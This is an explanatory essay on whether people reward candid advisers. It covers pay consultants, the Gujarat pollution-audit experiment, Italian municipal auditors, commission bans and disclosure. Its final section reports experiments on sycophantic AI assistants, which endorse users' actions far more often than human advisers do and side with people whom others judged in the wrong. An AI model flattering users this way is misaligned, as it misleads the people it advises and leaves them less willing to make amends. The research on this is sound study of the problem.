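| What she is buying | When she hires | What she does with the report | If the consultants contradict her |
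|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Before she has decided | Uses it, whoever else sees it | She checks their facts and may follow them |
| A challenge | When she has a plan but could still change it | Revises or drops the plan if it fails | She hires them again |
| Backing | After she has decided | Shows it to the board or staff | She asks for changes, buries the report or goes elsewhere |

A report from consultants who always agree with their clients does little to persuade anyone, so even a manager who wants only backing has a reason to choose a firm that looks independent.

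### Pay consultants

The best data are about consultants who advise boards on chief executives' pay. They supply figures on pay elsewhere, choose which companies to compare with and recommend a package. *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025) reports that about 90% of large American companies use them. Companies have had to name them publicly since 2006. The chief executive usually wants a high recommendation, while the board is supposed to want a suitable one. In about 90% of cases, the board or its pay committee hires the consultant. The investor Warren Buffett doubts that having the board hire them helps much. In 2017 he asked his shareholders what consultant would ever get another assignment after recommending pay in the bottom quarter.

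For *Paying For Advice*, Bender (2008) interviewed directors, personnel managers and consultants at 12 large British companies between 2001 and 2003. Some were open about wanting backing. One director called part of the process "a covering of the back", and personnel managers at two companies found that the pay committee was more likely to approve their proposals if consultants had signed them off. Consultants described executives pressing them to change their reports. One recalled proposals then going to the committee without the consultants' name on them, and wasn't sure the committee knew why. More than one consultant said a firm could lose its appointment if a plan it had designed paid the executives too little.

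Bender also found clients who wanted something else. One committee chair thought a certain firm always told companies they were underpaying, but he still bought its data because he could allow for the slant. Another committee replaced its consultants because they had been there a long time and had grown close to management. Twelve companies are too few to show how common this is, but the interviews suggest that people in the same company want different things from the same consultant.

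### Do consultants with more to lose recommend higher pay?

Many consultants who advised a company on pay also sold its managers other services, such as benefits administration. Hamed Mahmudi, a finance researcher, told the University of Delaware that such firms earned 11 times as much from these other services as from pay advice. They could therefore lose far more than the contract for pay advice if they annoyed the chief executive.

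*Conflicts of Interest Among Executive Compensation Consultants*, a 2007 report by the staff of a US House of Representatives committee, found that the median chief executive's salary was 67% higher at companies whose consultants had the largest conflicts than at companies without conflicted consultants. The comparison is crude because big, complicated companies pay their chief executives more and also buy more services. Researchers who adjusted for such differences disagree about whether a pay gap remains. *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants* (Murphy and Sandino, 2010) found higher pay in the United States and Canada where the consultant sold other services. *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* (Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker, 2012) found no such gap among 2,110 companies.

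Armstrong and colleagues found that companies with weaker governance paid their chief executives more and were also more likely to use consultants. But when they compared companies with similar governance and finances, those with consultants did not pay significantly more. Conyon, Hass and colleagues report in *Do Compensation Consultants Drive Up CEO Pay?* that the estimated effect of consultants on pay at British companies depends partly on the statistical method. In *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (2020), Murphy and Sandino concluded that conflicts of interest explain part of the higher pay at companies with consultants, but that most of it comes from the more complex pay plans that consultants introduce.

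All these studies measured what the chief executive was paid, not what the consultant recommended. If a board ignored a consultant's advice to pay less, the consultant would still look generous in the data.

### What happened when companies had to disclose the fees

The SEC (2009), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule that tested the cross-selling theory. From February 2010, a company that paid its pay consultant more than $120,000 for other services had to disclose its fees for both those services and the pay advice. Several of the largest consulting firms responded by spinning off businesses that advised only on pay. Chu, Faasse and Rau report in their 2014 summary, *New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, that specialists' share of the market rose from 47% to 79% by 2012.

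Chu and colleagues found that companies that moved to a specialist paid their chief executives 9.7% more than similar companies that stayed with a multi-service firm. They should have paid less if the other services had been inflating pay. Some of them may have wanted a consultant who looked independent and would still recommend high pay. The published version, *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay?*, is more cautious, concluding that the rule separated companies that probably used consultants to justify excessive pay from those that used them to set pay well, and that neither kind of consultant is always trustworthy or always compromised.

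The higher pay may also have compensated chief executives for risk. Bakke and Mahmudi (2019), in *Does Independent Advice to the Board Affect CEO Compensation?*, studied companies whose consultants had separated from a larger firm. Switching to the independent business tied the chief executive's pay more closely to performance. Someone whose pay depends more on results will normally want higher average pay, so a larger package isn't necessarily more generous.

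Who hired the consultant also seems to matter. Chu and colleagues found that median chief executive pay was 12.9% lower where only the board had a consultant than where management had also hired one. But a chief executive powerful enough to hire their own consultant might have earned more anyway.

### Which consultants lose the job

In *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion*, Goh and Gupta (2010) studied large British companies between 2002 and 2008, looking for the kind of opinion shopping that researchers had found in auditing. Executives at companies that changed their main consultant got bigger salary rises that year. Their packages also had more bonus and fewer shares, which made their pay less risky. Goh and Gupta call this "some evidence" of shopping. Chacon and colleagues point out that total pay did not rise after a switch, and that the study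 didn't separate executives who had been underpaid from those who had been overpaid.

Chacon and colleagues studied pay consultants at 989 large American companies from 2007 to 2014. They estimated each chief executive's expected pay from the company's industry, size and share performance and the executive's experience, and treated any gap between this and actual pay as the consultant's error. About 21% of companies changed consultant each year. They were more likely to do so when the chief executive was overpaid, while underpayment made no clear difference. Buffett's view predicts instead that consultants lose their jobs when the chief executive is paid too little.

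The effect was fairly small. A one-standard-deviation increase in overpayment raised the chance of a change from about 21% to 22%. When Chacon and colleagues compared overpaying companies with similar ones that didn't overpay, the overpaying companies were four to five percentage points more likely to make a change. After a change, overpaid chief executives' pay fell by about $213,700 (the average package in the sample was $7.6 million), and shareholders gave the directors more votes at the next election.

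Overpayment led more companies to dismiss their consultants only where the board was independent of the chief executive. It had no clear effect where the chief executive had been in office longer than at least half of the directors, and so had probably influenced their appointment. The effect of overpayment was larger from 2011, when American shareholders began voting on executives' pay.

Chu and colleagues seem to contradict this, as they found that companies were less likely to replace a consultant after the chief executive's pay went up. But pay often goes up in good years, when a board has little reason to change anything, and Chacon and colleagues found that companies changed consultants more often after poor share returns. The chief executive's pay relative to pay at similar companies is a better measure of whether a consultant was too generous, though it still assumes that the board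 followed the consultant's advice.

These are actual decisions about who keeps a contract, not ratings. But when a consultant tells the board to pay the chief executive less, the advice is unwelcome to the chief executive, not to the directors who decide whether to renew the contract. An independent board can therefore protect a critic of the chief executive without wanting to be criticized itself.

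### Management consultants

Ordinary management consultants can be useful. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free help from a large consulting firm. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't adopted the recommended practices before because they doubted the practices would be profitable, so the consultants corrected a mistaken belief as well as supplying know-how. Because the help was free, the experiment doesn't show that the owners would have paid for it.

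Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, used Belgian tax records of payments between businesses from 2002 to 2023 to see which firms pay for consultants. The main clients were large firms with high output per worker. The most and least profitable firms hired consultants more than those in the middle. The Irish Times' *Are consultants really an utter waste of time and money?* (2025) reports that productivity gains were larger at firms that started out less productive.

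That pattern fits firms buying knowledge they lack, but it doesn't rule out managers hiring consultants to back them. If our manager had already decided to close an inefficient factory and a consultant's report helped her persuade the board, productivity might rise just as much. Tax records show what a firm paid its consultants, but not what they advised or what the manager had wanted to hear.

We can also learn little from them about loyalty. Firms tend to hire consultants for occasional projects, so a client who doesn't return the next year may have been satisfied. There is almost no direct evidence on whether managers rehire consultants who have contradicted them. To get it, a researcher would need to know what the manager planned before the project, what the consultants advised and who won the next contract. Consulting firms probably have much of this information but little reason to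 publish it.

### Colleagues who criticise and colleagues who flatter

Employees can stop going to a critical colleague for advice, even if they usually can't fire that person. *Shopping for Confirmation* (Green, Gino and Staats, 2016) followed about 250 employees of an American food-processing company. They reviewed themselves and each other every December and listed their working relationships every January. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague whose review was harsher than their own. Roberto (2016) quotes an article in which Gino put the increase at 44% for a review one point lower on a seven-point scale. When employees had to keep working with the critic, they looked for new contacts elsewhere in the company. Their performance was worse over the following year.

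Harsh reviews could result from relationships that were already failing, so Green and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 305 students wrote a short story, rated its creativity and received a partner's rating two points above or below their own. Of those who got the higher rating, 70% wanted to work with the partner on a later quiz, compared with 56% of those who got the lower one. In a further experiment, students who had a chance to affirm their own worth beforehand didn't find the criticism threatening and kept the relationship. This suggests that students rejected critical partners because they disliked the criticism. If they had concluded that the partner was a poor judge of stories, feeling better about themselves shouldn't have changed their minds.

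One reason to give these results less weight is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Harvard revokes tenure from professor for first time in eight decades* reports that the university had found research misconduct in four of her papers about dishonesty, which Gino denies. The feedback study isn't one of the four, but other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the 44% figure.

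Chief executives hear less criticism than most people because their subordinates have reasons to agree with them, as the theory of yes-men describes. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed American chief executives and the people around them. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement had more confidence in their own judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. Poor performance then lasted longer, and they were more likely to lose their jobs. The causation may run partly the other way, because overconfident bosses may teach their colleagues to agree with them.

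### People who ask for criticism

Some people do seek out criticism. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, found that people want more negative feedback as they become more expert. Advanced students of French were more interested than beginners in a teacher who focused on their mistakes. Finkelstein and Fishbach suggest that beginners are still wondering whether to carry on, and praise strengthens their commitment, while experts are already committed and want to know what they still have to improve.

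In Schoar and Sun's study, the financially literate investors lowered their ratings most when advice contradicted them, which seems to be the opposite result. But advanced French students go to class to improve and accept that the teacher speaks the language better. The literate investors had no such reason to defer to the adviser, and the advice they disliked most was probably wrong. Expertise may make people keener to hear about their own errors and also quicker to reject a critic they think is mistaken.

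Companies also pay outsiders to find faults in their computer systems. Some hire penetration testers, who try to break in as a criminal would. Others offer bug bounties, which pay people only if they report a genuine security flaw. Part of this demand comes from third parties, such as the payment card industry, which requires many companies that handle card data to test their defences every year.

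Testers can also prove they are right, which few advisers can do. A tester who has copied the customer database doesn't need the client to trust her judgement, and the client can fix the hole before a thief finds it. The person who hired her usually didn't write the flawed software, so hearing about the flaw is less embarrassing. A clean report is harder to judge, since the client can't tell whether the system is safe or the tester gave up early. A consultant who thinks the factory should stay open is in a weaker position than even a tester with a clean report, because he can't prove that closing it would be a mistake and he is criticising the plan of the manager who hired him.

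## What has made human advisers more candid?

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court responded by ordering the dirtier plants to commission environmental audits, in addition to the state's own inspections. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

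*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors. It is the best available evidence on how to make advisers more candid, because the researchers randomly chose which plants came under the new rules and measured the pollution themselves. A false pollution reading is also much easier to prove than insincere advice about a fund or a factory.

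### A market in clean reports

The court had expected some auditors to cheat. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

None of this worked very well. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Prices also suggested this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800 in travel, sampling and laboratory work, but plants paid about $480 on average, and some people said a report could be bought for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

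The low prices also drove good auditors away. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, 3ie, Duflo and colleagues say that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses and moved into consulting because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers made three changes in the first year. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to use. They paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. They also sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within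 a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings would be repeated.

In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy without changing average pay. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the colleges' readings.

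Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors at the reformed plants still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and their reports depended on who had hired them. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules. The reform therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

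### Did the plants clean up?

Six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants audited under the new rules than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that helped to run the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

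The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found more than ten times the limit.

Accurate reports seem to have mattered because someone was ready to act on them. In a parallel trial, the regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants. Those plants got more warnings, but early results showed no significant fall in their pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections led mostly to threats and to few additional costly penalties.

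### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would have worked alone.

| Part of the reform | What it was meant to stop | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants hiring lenient auditors and dropping strict ones | An auditor on a low fee would still skip the measurements |
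| Fixed fee from a central pool | Plants paying for a clean report | Plants could still pay bribes, or shop for a lenient auditor |
| Back-checks | False readings going unnoticed | A lenient auditor would still win more business |
| Accuracy bonus | Careful auditors earning no more than careless ones | Nobody can measure accuracy without back-checks |

Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks helped too. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had just had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that checks could happen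 there too.

Proper audits cost about $400 more per plant each year, and back-checks another $180. Duflo and colleagues estimate total costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. But they had to value those benefits using pollution charges from other countries, and they call the result far from definitive. They also warn that the gains might shrink after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

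Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors statewide in 2015. The regulator's leaders had approved the changes three years earlier, but the court also had to consent. Software now picks the auditor, so regulators can't influence the choice either. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports at their desks and had not introduced back-checks in the field. The experiment doesn't show whether the reform works without back-checks.

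Other Indian states studied the scheme but did not change their own rules. National rules came into force on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary by the exam-preparation site Vision IAS, says the national rules also assign auditors at random.

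### Changing who chooses

Italy provides a larger test of random assignment, without the bonuses used in Gujarat. Italian towns must have their budgets approved by professional auditors, who also advise the town during a three-year term. Mayors chose these auditors until 2011, when the national government, in the middle of a debt crisis, decided to draw their names at random instead.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had already adopted the reform with towns still waiting to. Each town adopted it when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors couldn't change that date. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they were checking, 57% had been reappointed for a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, all three figures were about 1% or lower.

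Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. The change came as soon as the new auditor arrived and lasted for the whole term. The towns collected over 20% more property tax, mostly by finding properties that had escaped it, and didn't cut spending. Mayors have little desire to chase voters for unpaid tax, and an auditor who hoped to be reappointed had little reason to insist. Consistent with this, the reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor had still been eligible for reappointment.

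Vannutelli measured town finances but not what auditors told mayors. Some of the effect also came from new auditors. Almost 14,000 joined the pool, and among small towns, most of the improvement was in those that drew a newcomer. But larger towns could only draw experienced auditors, and their finances improved too.

A random draw can also pick someone who doesn't know the job. In another version of the paper's summary, Vannutelli reports larger effects where the auditor had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and using what auditors know. If mayors had been picking auditors for skill as well as loyalty, auditors drawn at random would have been less skilled on average.

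Giving the choice of auditor to an audit committee is a gentler approach, because the company keeps control but its managers lose some of it. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, looked at cases between 1988 and 1999 in which large audit firms had warned that a client might fail. Auditors were safer from dismissal when committee members were more independent, knew more about governance and owned fewer shares. Independent members were also more likely to leave the committee after the auditor had been dismissed, which suggests that protecting a critical auditor, or failing to, had personal consequences for them.

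Companies with independent committees may simply have had managers who tolerated criticism. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality*, a later study of the same kind of warning, found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and whether the auditor kept the job. By then the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had required independent committees at all listed companies, so there may have been less difference between good and bad committees for the study to detect.

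Audit committees can also protect the wrong auditor. Fan (2016), in *Audit Committee-Auditor Interlocking, Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality*, studied companies that had corrected their published accounts. A company was less likely to dismiss its auditor if a member of its audit committee also sat on the audit committee of another client of the same audit firm. Audit quality was later lower at the companies that kept their auditor. So an auditor's job security is a poor measure of candour unless we know why the committee kept the auditor.

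Compulsory rotation lets the company choose its auditor but limits how long the auditor has to please it. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the act required only the lead partners to rotate. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. Gujarat's three-year limit shows the weakness of rotation, because an auditor who has to leave one plant still needs a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

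The main drawback of rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the business. Italy has required rotation for listed companies since 1975, and a 2015 study by Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and others found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. The study compared auditors at different stages of their terms, so it measures the effect of unfamiliarity better than it measures any gain in independence. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors should probably be assigned for longer than a year because they need time to learn a client's books.

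American mortgage lending had a similar problem with home appraisers. A valuation below the agreed price can stop a sale, and the loan officer then earns nothing. From May 2009, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy most American mortgages, refused to buy loans if staff or brokers who stood to earn from the loan had picked the appraiser. Lenders could still order the valuation through a separate department or an outside firm.

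The economists Lei Ding and Leonard Nakamura studied approved and rejected loan applications from around that time and concluded that the code made inflated valuations less likely and valuations below the sale price significantly more common. It also made mortgages harder to get just after the financial crisis, when prices were already weak. Some of those refusals would have saved buyers from overpaying, but others probably stopped sound purchases, because appraisers who no longer fear losing work over low valuations may become too cautious.

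### Changing who pays

Advisers might be more candid if someone other than the client paid them. Credit ratings allow a fairly direct comparison, because most rating agencies charge the companies they rate but a few charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

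Companies usually pay for their own ratings, partly because investors can't easily organize to share the cost of a rating that anyone can copy. A central pool like Gujarat's avoids this problem, but it needs an authority that can make everyone contribute.

Financial regulators have mostly tackled commissions instead. The UK, the Netherlands and Australia banned them for a wide range of advice in or around 2013, so clients had to pay advisers openly. Nobody randomised these bans, and evaluations mostly compare the market before and after. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the British regulator found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. That suggests advisers had been favouring products that paid them more, as Mullainathan and colleagues' mystery shoppers found in America.

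The usual objection to banning commissions is that people with modest savings won't pay a visible fee and so get no advice. The number of British advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, and a government review in 2016 concluded that advice was often too expensive for people with small sums. But Britain raised the qualifications that advisers needed at the same time, which also drove some out. Australia lost an even larger share of its advisers after 2018, but by then it had introduced stricter exams and most of its big banks were leaving the business. The bans may have reduced access to advice, but these figures can't show by how much.

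A ban on commissions removes an adviser's reason to please fund companies, but it may give him more reason to please his clients, who become his only source of income. A client who wants last year's best fund may still leave if he refuses to sell it to her, even though he no longer earns a commission on the sale. The evaluations measured which products people bought, but not whether advisers contradicted their clients more often.

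### Telling clients about the conflict

Disclosure is cheaper than a ban and leaves everyone free to choose. In theory, a client who knows that her adviser has something to sell will discount what he says. Viewers in Schoar and Sun's study did roughly that when an adviser mentioned a commission, but the advisers were actors following a script, so the study didn't test whether disclosing their pay changes the advice that advisers give.

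In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, others if it was high. Half of the participants whose advisers gained from high estimates were told about this incentive.

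Disclosure made the advisers more biased. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. Participants who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They made larger errors and earned less than participants who hadn't been told. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt that a warned client had only herself to blame.

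The result doesn't prove that disclosure always backfires. The advisers had no reputation to protect, and nobody compared their figures with the coins in front of the client, whereas real advisers may want their clients to come back. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow his advice, because refusing now looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

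A client can learn from disclosure why an adviser might be wrong, but not whether he is. Gujarat's back-checks provided that missing information to a regulator who could use it.

### Making patients hear a second doctor

From the 1970s, some American insurers and public health programmes would pay in full for certain operations only if the patient had seen a second surgeon. In most schemes, the patient had to hear the second opinion but could still go ahead with the operation if the second surgeon disagreed.

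A 1974 study by Eugene McCarthy and Geraldine Widmer followed patients in New York whose unions offered second opinions. The second surgeon failed to confirm about 18% of recommended operations in the compulsory schemes and about 30% in the voluntary ones, probably because patients who chose to ask for another opinion had the more doubtful recommendations. The compulsory schemes reached people who wouldn't have asked, but they also paid for many more consultations that changed nothing.

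When Massachusetts made second opinions compulsory for some operations in its health programme for poor people, rates of those operations fell by about 20%, according to a 1982 evaluation by Suzanne Martin and others. Part of the fall may have come from surgeons recommending fewer doubtful operations because they knew a colleague would review them. The evaluation compared rates before and after the requirement, and lower rates don't show that patients were healthier, since some who avoided an operation may have needed it. The requirement also delayed treatment for patients who still had the operation.

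### Did clients come to want candour?

Random assignment produced the largest measured gains, because clients could no longer choose their advisers. Plants in Gujarat couldn't drop an auditor for being strict, and mayors in Italy couldn't reappoint a friendly one. Appraisal reform similarly stopped loan officers from choosing their appraisers. Where second opinions were compulsory, patients got one whether or not they wanted it, but they still made the final decision.

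Audit committees come closer to raising demand for candor, because they let people with more reason to value a warning choose the auditor, though managers may want a lenient auditor as much as before. Commission bans and disclosure were meant to help clients choose better advisers. Clients seem to prefer advisers without conflicts of interest, but neither remedy has been shown to make clients more willing to pay someone who disagrees with them.

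Even Gujarat's old market had a little demand for accuracy. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accurate reports could charge more. If regulators published the results of back-checks, lenders and customers might start to reward plants that used such auditors, as investors sometimes reward companies that move to a better audit firm. The experiment didn't test this, because the results went only to the regulator, in summary form.

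People checked by strict auditors don't seem to have grown to like them. In December 2019, seven years after the first random draws of auditors, Italy's larger municipalities negotiated with the national government and regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

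## Which AI assistants do people prefer in experiments?

Most people can choose their AI assistant and switch to another in a minute if they don't like what they hear. To find out what users like, researchers have randomly assigned them assistants that differ in how readily they agree with the user.

In most of these experiments, people preferred an assistant that took their side to one that criticised them. But when two economists offered people assistants that agreed with them more than ordinary ones do, people liked those assistants slightly less.

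### Agreement or criticism

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026 by the Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel described on Reddit, where strangers had voted that this person was in the wrong. They didn't know about the vote, and read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI assistant over eight rounds of live chat. Some got an assistant that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved.

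Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic assistant's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and they rated their likelihood of coming back with similar questions about 13% higher. The 13% is a difference in average ratings, about 0.6 points on the scale in the live chat, so it doesn't mean that 13% more people would return.

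Investors in Schoar and Sun's study gave lower ratings to unwelcome advice but not to the adviser. These participants thought less of the assistant as well, much as cancer patients thought less of a doctor who was less hopeful. The participants' personality, background and attitude to AI made no significant difference to how strongly they preferred agreement.

Hurt feelings can't fully explain the preference, because it was at least as strong in the imagined quarrels, where the reply criticised somebody else's behaviour, as in the real ones. Participants also often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Some of them probably took agreement as a sign of quality. That mistake is easy to make about a quarrel, because later events are unlikely to show who was right.

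In the live chat, agreement also left people feeling 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than criticism did. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. If the Reddit voters were right, participants in the imagined quarrels rated the worse advice more highly.

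### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 AI models with human advisers, and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In the underlying figures, this is a difference of 49 percentage points, not a ratio.

On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or wanted to do 39% of the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the least agreeable model did so 77% of the time, 38 percentage points above the human rate, and the most agreeable did so 94% of the time, 55 points above it. The average gap was 48 points, so the average model endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase over the human rate would give only about 58%.

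Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero, so a ratio can't be calculated. The headline figure of 49 is roughly the average of 48 and 51.

The models were therefore more sycophantic than the headline suggests, though the method exaggerates the gap in some ways. The human rate is zero by design, because the researchers picked posts where the voters had gone against the author. They also counted only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. A model that usually set out pros and cons would still get a high score if it nearly always approved when it did take a side. Models also varied widely. On the Reddit posts, Google's Gemini took the author's side in 18% of cases and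 Alibaba's Qwen in 79%.

### Changing the tone and labelling the source

According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the critical assistant to stay polite, so rudeness probably doesn't explain its low ratings. One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also compared a warm style with a neutral one.

Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how far a reply swayed people's judgement, how highly they rated it or whether they said they would return. In either tone, sycophantic replies swayed people, and people liked agreement more than criticism. Tone had one modest effect. Agreement raised trust in the assistant's integrity less when the tone was warm, perhaps because it looked more like flattery.

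In the other experiment with imagined quarrels, all the replies were written by AI, but half the participants believed a person had written theirs. Those who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower and trusted it less. Believing the author was human raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points, while a reply that agreed with the participant raised it by 0.68. But agreement influenced participants' judgement just as much when they knew it came from an AI. Labelling replies as AI-written may therefore reduce goodwill towards an AI company without making its users more careful.

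### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want more sycophancy than they get now. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to put in shares, how much tax someone owed and how much to give a stranger. In the giving task, each participant had $3 and could send any part of it to the stranger. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost.

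Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a little or a lot. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, discuss the decision with an ordinary chatbot, or discuss it with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%.

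The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, also chosen at random, so the effect of extra sycophancy can be compared with the effect of a newer model.

| What participants reported | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

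Overall, participants wanted the same chatbot again after 65% of chats. The 1.5-point drop falls just short of statistical significance, so extra sycophancy may have made no difference to this choice. But the estimate is precise enough to rule out a sizeable preference for sycophancy. Participants cared more about whatever made GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o.

The ordinary chatbot also brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions closer together. Without AI, their choices were about one standard deviation apart, and a chat with the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

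One explanation is that a sycophantic assistant can still be informative. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and on questions with a right answer, people made smaller errors after talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also expect assistants to take their side and allow for this. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than people who used it less. If users do allow for the bias, an assistant gains little by agreeing with them more.

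The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between the two groups almost unchanged. It also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Yet participants rated it only 0.07 points less useful, so they seem to have barely noticed these shortcomings. This suggests that users may not reward candour even after experiencing its benefits.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that changes of mind were more closely associated with the balance of arguments for and against than with how much the chatbot flattered or agreed with the participant. They found no evidence that participants took opposing arguments more seriously when the chatbot also offered plenty of supporting ones. But participants steered these conversations themselves, so the results are only suggestive.

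### Are assistants getting more sycophantic?

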